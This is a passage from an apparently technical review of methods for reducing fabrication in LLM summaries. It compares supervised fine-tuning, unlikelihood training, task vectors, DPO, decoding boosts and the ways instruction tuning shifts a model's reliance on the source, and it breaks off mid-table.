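Faithfulness scores also don't measure what a summary leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omitted fact leaves no text to check, so a fully supported summary can still lack a decision or a condition that matters. Models can rank very differently on faithfulness and completeness. In *SAUCE* (2026), which tested summaries of conversations, GPT-4o was the most faithful of four models but included less detail than the much smaller Mistral-7B. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that models that reason before answering gave more complete summaries but were no more faithful. The reasoning version of one large Qwen3 model scored 93.9 per cent on faithfulness, compared with 95.3 per cent for the ordinary version.

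A study of fine-tuning on grounded examples should therefore report fabrications, omitted key facts, length and copying for the same set of sources. It should count fabrications both per summary and per claim, and have people check at least a sample. Coverage and density are easy-to-compute measures of copying, but the error rate among sentences the model did not copy is more informative than either. Researchers could add these figures to the hospital experiment using the released letters.

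Studies should also test the model without fine-tuning using a prompt that asks it to copy. When Long and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to select relevant sentences and put them in order, its average score from two automatic checkers was 91.4, compared with 70.7 for a more standard prompt. Those checkers may favour copied text, but if a fine-tuned model scores no better than the original model with this prompt, fine-tuning has little benefit for a user who doesn't mind copied sentences.

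## Is training on good summaries enough, or do other methods do better?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on good summaries but not on examples of the mistakes it tends to make. Other methods include such examples, either by marking errors in bad summaries or by pairing a better summary with a worse one. In small models, these methods have improved faithfulness more than SFT alone. But the advantage shrinks as models get larger, and OpenAI's first widely used preference-trained model made things up more often than its SFT-only version.

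### What good summaries leave out

SFT does discourage errors indirectly. In the earlier furosemide example, training on summaries that name the drug without a dose makes the model less likely to add one.

Fine-tuning on a good summary directly trains the model's word choices only at points that occur in that summary. Suppose the target summary says "Keep taking your water tablet", while the model would have written "We increased your furosemide to 80 mg". Nothing in the target resembles that sentence, so imitating the target may do little to stop the model from writing "80" once it has written "We increased your furosemide to". To train against the error directly, developers need an example that contains it.

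### Three ways to train on marked errors

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* compared three ways of using such examples. GPT-4o marked unfaithful passages in summaries written by four small models. Summaries without marks are the good examples, and the rest are the bad ones. The bad examples get a weight of ε, a number between 0 and 1, and the good ones get 1 − ε.

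Gradient ascent uses the ordinary SFT loss on good examples. On bad ones it reverses the sign and counts only the set *H* of marked tokens:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \varepsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Lowering this loss makes the marked tokens less likely. Unlikelihood training also uses the SFT loss on good examples, but on bad ones it raises the probability of writing anything other than the marked token:

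$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\varepsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training differ in how strongly they suppress a token that is already improbable. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. For a marked token with probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is ε(1 − *p*) under gradient ascent and ε*p* under unlikelihood training. At *p* = 0.6, these are 0.4ε and 0.6ε. At *p* = 0.01, they are 0.99ε and 0.01ε. Unlikelihood training therefore weakens as the token becomes rare, while gradient ascent gets stronger, and its loss can keep falling because log *p* has no lower limit.

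This probably explains why the weight ε affected the two methods differently. Gradient ascent helped slightly at ε = 0.01, but larger weights made the models worse and eventually unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped at ε = 0.7.

The third method works on the weights directly. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then added part of the first change and subtracted part of the second:

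$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \varepsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}$$

τ_neg is meant to capture a tendency to make errors, but it must also capture how to write a summary, since most of the text in an unfaithful summary is usually fine. At ε = 0.3, the setting in the main results, whatever the two vectors have in common gets a weight of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This keeps the final model closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning would, which could change its faithfulness even if the subtraction removes no errors.

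### Scores for the three methods

The baseline was SFT on the unmarked summaries alone. The researchers tested every version on 2,819 news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o rated how consistent each summary was with its source, on a scale of 1 to 5. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Model | SFT | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.02 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.95 |
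| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.52 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.63 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 4.74 |

Unlikelihood training scored higher than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for every model on every dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was about a third of the difference between the SFT score and a perfect 5. Gradient ascent made little difference. The paper concludes that all three methods improve faithfulness, but the third, subtracting a task vector, lowered the smallest model's rating on all three datasets.

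A different method does best on each of the other two measures. On AlignScore, an automatic consistency checker, the task vector did best for Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.92 to 0.94, compared with about 0.92 for unlikelihood training and 0.90 to 0.91 for SFT. BARTScore measures how easily a separate model could reconstruct the source from the summary. The researchers drew no conclusions from it because it often contradicted the other scores. Still, it rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons for unlikelihood training and fell in nearly all of them for task vectors, which is some further support for unlikelihood training.

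In one example chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday, and he tells her to text him the store's address. The SFT model wrote that Robert would help by providing the address. After gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he had asked for it. The task-vector version wrote that Pam had asked for help with shopping, cooking and cleaning, but those were her reasons for being too busy to get the balloons.

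The comparison favours the new methods because they had more training. The baseline learned from 64,219 summaries, while the new methods also used a different kind of data, 47,678 summaries with marked errors. GPT-4o both marked those errors and gave the ratings in the table. The study doesn't report how long the summaries were or how much they copied from the source, either of which could raise the ratings, and it didn't test the models without fine-tuning. It therefore suggests that marked errors add something to SFT on clean summaries, but doesn't show how much better the result is than prompting alone.

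### Preference training in InstructGPT

Preference training needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better, without marks on particular words. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. Then people ranked several model-written answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to give better answers higher scores. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected one *y*_l, its loss is

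$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the first answer wins. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored higher.

The researchers also measured how often the models made things up on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The rate was 41 per cent for GPT-3 and 21 per cent for InstructGPT.

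That comparison leaves out the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The paper shows that model's rate only in a chart, but OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the number. The table also includes scores (higher is better) on TruthfulQA, a set of closed-book questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Made things up on closed-domain tasks (%) | TruthfulQA score (%) |
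|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4 | 22.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2 | 41.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the fabrication rate by about four-fifths, to 7.8 per cent, but preference training then more than doubled it. The paper gives a rate of 21 per cent for InstructGPT, the preference-trained model. The announcement gives a lower rate without explaining the difference, but that rate is still far above 7.8 per cent.

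The likely reason is that the people ranking answers for training were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness, so a fuller answer could rank higher despite an invented detail. The supervised model may also have learned to write less, because many of the human-written answers it imitated were only a sentence or two long. OpenAI did not separate these effects.

The pattern is reversed on TruthfulQA, where supervised fine-tuning barely changed the score and preference training doubled it. InstructGPT was more truthful about the world than the supervised model but less faithful to its prompts.

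These results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a model today. GPT-3 had not been trained as an assistant, so the supervised stage also taught it to follow instructions, and summaries were a small part of the data. The results do show that preference training can increase fabrication when the preferred answers aren't chosen for faithfulness. Preference training reduced fabrication in the hospital study by Seethakantha and colleagues, where each preferred summary was a corrected version of the rejected one.

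### Pairs that differ only in their errors

Many developers now skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *p*_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β controls how far the new model can drift from it. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred summary while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when both summaries become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor.

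The formula also shows why the choice of pairs matters. Suppose two summaries are identical up to "Continue furosemide", where the preferred one stops and the rejected one adds "at 40 mg". The tokens before that point contribute equally to both terms and cancel out, so training acts on the decision to add a dose. If the summaries also differ in tone and sentence length, the model can lower the loss by adopting the preferred style, which affects every sentence, whereas the error may take up only a few words.

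For TrueBrief, Lakara and colleagues paired each preferred summary, an existing reference, with a rejected version that a program made in two steps. The program first found named entities in the reference and had a language model replace them with close but false values, which produces contradictions. It then had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase one or more sentences and add details, which produces fabrications. The rest of the summary stayed the same.

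The researchers tried several mixtures of errors on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. They scored the model by the share of statements in its summaries that GPT-4o judged faithful.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| False entities | 0.71 |
| False entities, heavy fabrication | 0.71 |
| False entities, light fabrication | 0.77 |
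| False entities, light and heavy fabrication | 0.74 |

False entities alone did not help, perhaps because they teach a model to get names right but not to leave out unsupported details. Adding light fabrication, in which Llama rewrote one sentence of the summary, gave the best score. Heavy fabrication, in which it rewrote at least half of the summary, gave no improvement.

Lakara and colleagues argue that when the rejected summary departs too far from the reference, the model learns the style of the preferred summary instead of learning to be faithful. Their procedure makes this plausible. When Llama rewrites one sentence, the rest still matches the reference, but when it rewrites the whole summary, the model can recognize the rejected version by Llama's style without checking the source. Having Llama rephrase the rejected summaries without adding errors would test this directly. If that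 changed the trained model's writing just as much, style would explain most of the effect.

The differences in the table are also small. The scores span only 0.06, and a separate table gives a standard deviation of 0.04 for the score of 0.77. The paper reports two sets of scores for the smallest model, with SFT at 0.73 in one and 0.75 in the other, so the advantage of DPO over SFT is either 0.04 or 0.02.

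Injected errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. *Span-Level Fine-Tuning* used real model errors for this reason, arguing that injected ones miss much of the variety. But developers know where the injected errors are, whereas a checker can miss real ones. Neither study compared the two kinds.

### The advantage shrinks with size

Lakara and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on four sizes of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o rated each summary's completeness from 1 to 5, using the reference summary as a guide.

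| Parameters | Faithfulness: untrained | SFT | DPO | Completeness: untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

DPO beat SFT on faithfulness for the two smaller models and tied with it for the two larger ones, partly because the larger models made few errors to begin with. For the 7-billion-parameter model, both methods mainly improved completeness. Some of that improvement may reflect a closer match to the reference summaries, which the judge was given.

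At each step up in size, the larger model without fine-tuning was more faithful than the smaller model after its best fine-tuning. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 without fine-tuning, compared with 0.77 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model after DPO.

Lakara and colleagues tried training against three corrupted versions of each summary instead of one, combining them in several ways. None of these variants scored higher on faithfulness than ordinary DPO at any size they tested.

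### Changing the choice of words instead of the weights

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change decoding, the step in which a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus δ to the logit of every token that appears in the source. This multiplies the odds of those tokens, relative to all others, by *e*^δ. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.50 each to "20", which is in the source, and "40", which is not. A bonus of 2 would raise the probability of "20" to 0.88.

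A second version sets the size of the bonus for each document. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the source, using a measure *D* that runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones:

$$\delta(D) = \delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})\,D$$

The bonus is larger when the source changes the model's predictions more. A third version also gives more of the bonus to tokens that look relevant at that point in the summary.

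Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. On XSum, the second version scored 15 to 17 points higher than the best of three rival decoding methods on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. With Llama 3, it scored 67 and the best rival scored 52. On CNN/Daily Mail, where most of the methods already scored above 85, the second version scored between half a point lower and about 3 points higher than the best rival. The more elaborate third version did worse than the second on XSum for all three models.

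The main results don't include ordinary decoding or a fine-tuned model, so they can't show whether boosting beats SFT. Boosting also encourages copying, which automatic measures can score too highly. The simple bonus doesn't depend on which of the source's words belong together. If the notes give 20 mg for furosemide and 40 mg for another drug, both numbers get the same bonus and their relative odds stay the same. The bonus can therefore discourage a number that is nowhere in the notes, but not the wrong number from the notes.

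### For whom does fine-tuning still pay?

Whether training on good summaries is enough depends partly on how often the available models fabricate without it. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from Vectara's second leaderboard, which uses a language model as judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate of the models listed, at 6.3 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among open models, the rate was 9.8 per cent for DeepSeek's R1, 16.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 20.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B.

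According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the leaderboard behind these rates covers summarizing, answering questions from supplied text, and turning data into prose. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Vectara has since built a harder test from a private set of articles, aimed at models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the articles are different, a higher rate on that test wouldn't mean models had become less faithful.

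Someone who can send documents to a leading model therefore has little reason to fine-tune a small one just to reduce fabrication. Leading models still make many errors at the 2025 rates, but the evidence that SFT reduces such errors comes from much weaker models. Choosing a more faithful model and checking its summaries against the source will probably reduce fabrication more.

Fine-tuning makes more sense for an organisation that has to run a small model on its own computers, such as a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient notes to an outside company. If the organisation's hardware can run a larger open model, the Qwen2.5 results suggest trying that first. If not, preference training on closely matched pairs is worth testing alongside SFT, since the smallest models gained most from it.

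Others need fine-tuning for a different reason, such as to match a house style or a fixed format for discharge letters. They should still clean the target summaries first. If the fine-tuned model still fabricates, a round of preference training can use its faulty summaries as the rejected examples and corrected versions as the preferred ones.

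## Does faithfulness carry over to other tasks and survive further training?

Fine-tuning on grounded examples can make a model more faithful on tasks it was not trained on, but later training on general instructions can undo much of the gain. How much of the gain remains seems to depend on whether the later examples also require the model to read a source. This matters to organisations that fine-tune a model on their own summaries, because they will probably use the model for other tasks and may train it again.

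### General training after grounded training

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and on two sets of questions with retrieved passages. They then fine-tuned it on about 257,000 general instructions and conversations, having removed any examples that gave the model a source to read.

GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But the faithfulness of its summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though every prompt told it not to add information beyond the text. Word overlap with the reference answers, measured by ROUGE, fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so a developer who tracked only ROUGE would have missed the drop in faithfulness. Short answers that the model had to copy from a passage became only slightly less faithful.

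Length explains only part of the drop in faithfulness. The general answers averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries, so Wu and colleagues looked separately at answers no longer than the reference and at answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, though further in the longer answers.

Less copying could explain another part of the drop. The faithfulness score came from an entailment model that compares single sentences of the answer with single sentences of the source and keeps the best match, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two parts of an article can score badly. If general training made the model paraphrase more, its score would have fallen even without new fabrications. Wu and colleagues had no human ratings that could separate paraphrasing from fabrication.

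### Grounded training after general training

Training in the opposite order damaged instruction following. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-7B, on the same grounded data, and its instruction-following score fell by 37.9 per cent, from 0.79 to 0.49. Many of the grounded answers were only a few words long, so the model also learned to give short answers. In a separate check on general instructions, the score fell by 36.8 per cent overall and by 22.0 per cent among answers whose length had changed little. Brevity might therefore account for about two-fifths of that loss.

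The simplest remedy is to mix the two kinds of data. Wu and colleagues tried this, repeating examples from the smaller datasets so that each contributed equally. They then added a second step, in which the mixed model wrote several answers to each of a few thousand training prompts at different sampling settings. Automatic judges scored every answer as

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{task}} + 2\,s_{\text{quality}}$$

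where *s*_task measures agreement with the reference answer, and *s*_quality is faithfulness for prompts with a source and instruction following for the rest. The best-rated answer to each prompt became a new target for a further round of SFT. The table gives faithfulness on two summarisation datasets, only the first of which was in the training data, and the instruction-following score.

| Training of Vicuna-7B | CNN/Daily Mail | WikiSum (unseen) | Instruction following |
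|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Grounded data only | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Grounded and general data mixed | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then 8,000 best-rated answers | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then 2,000 best-rated answers | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

(The first 0.95 may be a misprint, since the average that the paper gives for that version implies about 0.85.)

Mixing alone recovered most of the lost instruction following and kept nearly all of the faithfulness. The further gain from best-rated answers is less secure, because the entailment model that helped choose the answers also produced the final scores. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch, as the 2,000-answer version did, increases the effect of that model's bias toward copied sentences. Testing on an unseen dataset doesn't solve this problem if the same model does the scoring.

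### Why reliance on the source rises and then falls

Wu and colleagues' second stage contained no sources, so the model unsurprisingly got worse at using them. But a model can also come to rely less on sources when every training example includes one. Goyal, Baek and colleagues found this in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024) by testing models repeatedly during instruction tuning, which is SFT on general requests and answers.

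Their tests used sources that conflict with the model's stored knowledge, because if a source is accurate, a correct answer could come from either the source or that knowledge. One test altered details in the biographies of 500 real people. Another asked 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. A third asked the model to end a famous saying with the wrong word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy." The researchers counted how often the model gave the answer the prompt called for.

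As Llama 2 7B trained on an early version of the Tülu instructions, this figure rose from about 30 per cent to 60 per cent, then fell to about 35 per cent. On the invented events, it rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent before declining. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the data once. Meanwhile, the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks, including a reading-comprehension test, kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred with two other models and two other instruction datasets, and telling the model in the prompt to prioritise the source did not prevent it.

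Goyal and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and Alpaca, another instruction dataset, to rule out two simple explanations for the model's falling reliance on the passage. The first was that the model was memorising facts that contradicted the test passages, but reliance still fell when they removed every training example that named a country or capital and tested the model on passages that gave false capitals. The second was that too few Alpaca examples contained a source, but reliance also fell when they kept only the 30 per cent that did. It fell even during training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

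SQuAD's training pairs are grounded examples, so grounding alone does not guarantee that a model will keep relying on the source. That also depends on whether the model could have produced the answer without the source. Goyal and colleagues give the example of one text about someone called Emmy, who plays the violin, and another about Einstein, who also plays it. A model has to read the first text to name Emmy's instrument, but it may already know Einstein's.

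Under the standard loss, a training example pushes up the raw score of the right token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose *p* starts at 0.05 for Emmy's violin and 0.60 for Einstein's. The pushes are then 0.95 and 0.40, so examples like Emmy's dominate, and the model learns to take the answer from the text. Later, *p* might be 0.98 for Emmy's and 0.90 for Einstein's, which makes the pushes 0.02 and 0.10. Examples like Einstein's now push five times as hard as examples like Emmy's, and if the model's memory predicts their answers better than the text does, they shift its attention from the text back to the name "Einstein".

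Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a very small transformer with one attention layer. For a test question whose source conflicts with a stored fact, they track

$$M = \frac{p_{\text{source}}}{p_{\text{source}} + p_{\text{memory}}}$$

the probability of the source's answer as a share of the probability of both answers. *M* rises after the first training step and falls after the second. The proof covers only those two steps, at a suitably chosen learning rate, so it shows that the mechanism is possible without establishing that it operates in a large model.

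An experiment on real data provides better evidence. The researchers measured the loss on each Alpaca answer with its source removed, then discarded the quarter of examples with the lowest loss, which the model could most easily answer without the source. After training on the rest, the model's reliance on the source barely dropped from its peak. The same filter prevented the drop on SQuAD. However, it somewhat reduced the Alpaca model's performance on ordinary benchmarks.

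For summaries, this suggests that private records make better training material than news about famous people. A model can't know a new patient's dose in advance, but it can guess that metformin is for diabetes, and once a target summary has mentioned heart failure, much of the next sentence may be predictable without the notes. Training repeatedly on the same records also makes them less useful. In Goyal and colleagues' small model, a single training step was enough to start linking a name directly to its answer. Once a model has learned that link, it can give the answer without using the source.

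A hospital could apply the same filter to its target summaries, but only after checking that the notes support them. The filter would tend to keep fabricated details, because they are also hard to predict without the source.

### Few instructions need their source

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) report in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that general instruction datasets contain few examples whose answers depend on text in the prompt. They classified examples by how much attention a model gave to the user's text while producing the answer. They also tested a very basic reading skill, the ability to find one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text, in eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For most of them, the instruction-tuned version missed more of the sentence's keywords than the base model did.

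Much of this loss disappeared when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B Chat missed 7.9 per cent of the keywords with the markers and 4.2 per cent without them. Evidently, the tuned models could still find the sentence but had learned to attend less to text marked as the user's. Artificially raising that attention reduced the error to 6.3 per cent, but slightly lowered the score on a test that involves arithmetic over a passage.

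Dropping the template isn't practical in a chat assistant, so Wang and colleagues added a special token to training prompts whose answers depended on the user's text. Users can add the token when they want the model to follow their text closely. In tests on three base models, this method improved performance on tasks that supply a source text and left general performance about the same.

Changing the training data is more direct. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 29,000 instructions, once with supporting passages and once without. When given a source at test time, the versions trained with passages scored an average of 5.5 points higher across eleven datasets. On questions whose passages contradict common knowledge, training with passages raised accuracy from 54 to 75 per cent for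 Llama 2, from 61 to 72 per cent for Llama 3.1 and from 58 to 71 per cent for Qwen2.5.

The decline that Goyal and colleagues found on SQuAD is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result. Lee and colleagues compared finished models, so the versions trained with passages may have been more faithful earlier in training and still finished ahead. Saving copies of the model during training and testing each on altered sources would show whether an earlier copy is more faithful.

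Training with passages made the models worse at closed-book questions, so Lee and colleagues also looked for a compromise. With the total number of examples fixed, an even mixture of examples with and without passages gave the best balance in a single model. Using two models, one for requests that came with a source and one for those that didn't, did slightly better, averaging 56.7 per cent against 55.6. The pattern was similar with LoRA. A hospital could load LoRA's added weights for discharge letters and leave them out for everything else, which may be the easiest way to protect a summariser from later training.

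### When is distrust of the source a fault?

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may be right to reject a false statement in its prompt. The study compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. One kind of prompt stated a falsehood in a single sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then began the sentence again and left the model to name the sport. Another kind put the same falsehood in a short, fluent passage with supporting detail. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models gave the false answer.

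| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject the bare sentence, but usually not the passage. Pandere and colleagues interpret this as calibrated scepticism towards unsupported claims. The difference may partly reflect repetition as well as evidence, because the passages stated the false answer three to five times. Goyal and colleagues' passages about invented events were also fluent, but models relied on them less as training went on.

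Tuning seems to have adjusted existing parts of the models, because largely the same attention heads (parts of the attention layers) determined whether the models used the source or their memory before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads that most promoted use of the source cut the base models' use of it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect. Like Wang and colleagues' result without the chat template, this suggests that tuning can hide a model's ability to follow the source without destroying it.

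It is reasonable to disregard a stray false sentence in the prompt when answering questions about the world, since someone who asks which sport Messi plays wants the truth. The prompts in this study also didn't instruct the models to rely on the supplied text, so there was no particular reason for their answers to follow it.

A summary, by contrast, should repeat the dose in the notes even if it is wrong. An unusual dose may be deliberate, and if it is a mistake, the next doctor still needs to see what the notes contain, perhaps with a warning. Hospital notes are also full of the bare statements that tuned models discount most, since a doctor may record a new dose once, in three words, without explaining it. Pandere and colleagues acknowledge that discounting such statements is a liability when a true update is stated tersely.

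Current models adapt to the task much better when the prompt states it explicitly. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, one-sentence documents that contradicted known facts. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed it nearly 100 per cent of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The declines in 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to how a leading model treats a clear request for a summary.

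Faithfulness also depends on factors other than the wording of the request. GPT-5.2, for example, scored lower on implausible passages. With no instruction about which source to trust, Claude followed the false document 99 per cent of the time, but only 85 per cent if it had already given its own answer in the conversation. All five models were also more likely to keep to the real facts when the subject was well known. The tests required copying one answer from one sentence, which is far easier than summarising ten days of notes.

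Training on conflicting sources can reduce the problem, but a model that learns to favour whatever contradicts its memory can become worse at reading accurate texts. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names to Alpaca, equal to 10 per cent of the dataset. The model then followed the altered biographies more often, but it did no better on the altered sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 per cent.

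*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes a more targeted method. A small classifier reads the model's internal state to detect which statements in the source conflict with stored knowledge, and fine-tuning then penalises the model for paying them too little attention:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{attention}}$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. On single-step questions with false passages, exact matches with the passage's answer rose from 64 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and accuracy on SQuAD rose from 45 to 56 per cent. The complete system also removes irrelevant statements from the source before passing it to the model, so the gains can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

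### Carrying over to other tasks

Several results suggest that training a model to use the source can also help on tasks outside the training data. Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna on other datasets, and its faithfulness on WikiSum more than doubled. Ren and colleagues' models did better on exam subjects outside their training. WikiSum is only a modest test of transfer, because it is still a summarisation task.

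Lee and colleagues tested a more distant task by giving their models trained with and without passages the same further training to describe images. The models first trained with passages mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the picture. The rate fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent with Llama 2, from 9.1 to 8.6 with Llama 3.1 and from 8.5 to 7.2 with Qwen2.5. Their descriptions also stayed more accurate towards the end, where errors usually accumulate, though not every score improved for every model.

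This is also a case of grounding surviving further training. The result may differ from that of Wu and colleagues' experiment because every image example gave the model something to consult, unlike their general instructions.

Transfer from a narrow task is less reliable. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) gave two 13-billion-parameter chat models, Orca and Vicuna, a list of random names and asked for the first few that began with a certain letter. A program can check the answers exactly, and stored knowledge doesn't help because the names are random. At first, most of the models' answers included names that weren't on the list.

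The researchers compared two ways of training on this task. One changed all the model's weights. The other kept them fixed and learned a short sequence of numbers to append to the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. In the main version of each, half of the training objective was to keep the model's answers to ordinary reading questions unchanged. The researchers then measured the percentage of outputs on three realistic tasks that GPT-4 judged to contain anything unsupported by the source.

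| Model | What was trained | Answers from web pages | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Nothing | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 |
| Orca | System message | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 |
| Orca | All weights | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna | Nothing | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 |
| Vicuna | System message | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 |
| Vicuna | All weights | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 |

Training the system message lowered the rate in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop was 18 points, for clinical reports that Orca wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. That is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Vicuna's 8-point drop on the same task is only about 1.6 standard errors.

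Training all the weights worked better on the list of names but made Orca worse on two of the realistic tasks. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model picked up accidental features of the exercise. For example, correct lists of names never contain line breaks, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks and stop a summary where a list should begin. A few added numbers in the system message have less room to encode such details. The grounded data in Wu and colleagues' experiment was much more varied, which may be why training all the weights did not prevent transfer there.

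Counting medical terms in the clinical reports shows how much of the improvement came from saying less. With the trained system message, Orca used 19 per cent fewer terms that were missing from the conversation and only 1 per cent fewer that were in it. Vicuna used 32 per cent fewer terms that were missing from the conversation but also 15 per cent fewer that were in it, so its reports became noticeably less informative. The worst case was Vicuna after training all its weights on names alone, without the ordinary reading questions. Its reports averaged 0.2 terms from the conversation, down from 17.6 before training.

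## Does fine-tuning on new facts make a model hallucinate?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In most experiments, this happens late in training, as the model memorises the new facts, and researchers have found several ways to limit it. This research uses "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a closed-book question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. That is an error of factuality, and none of these experiments measured fabrication in summaries.

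### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short questions about people, places and works. To find out which facts were new to the model, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, or 170 answers per question in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

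| Group | Most likely answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
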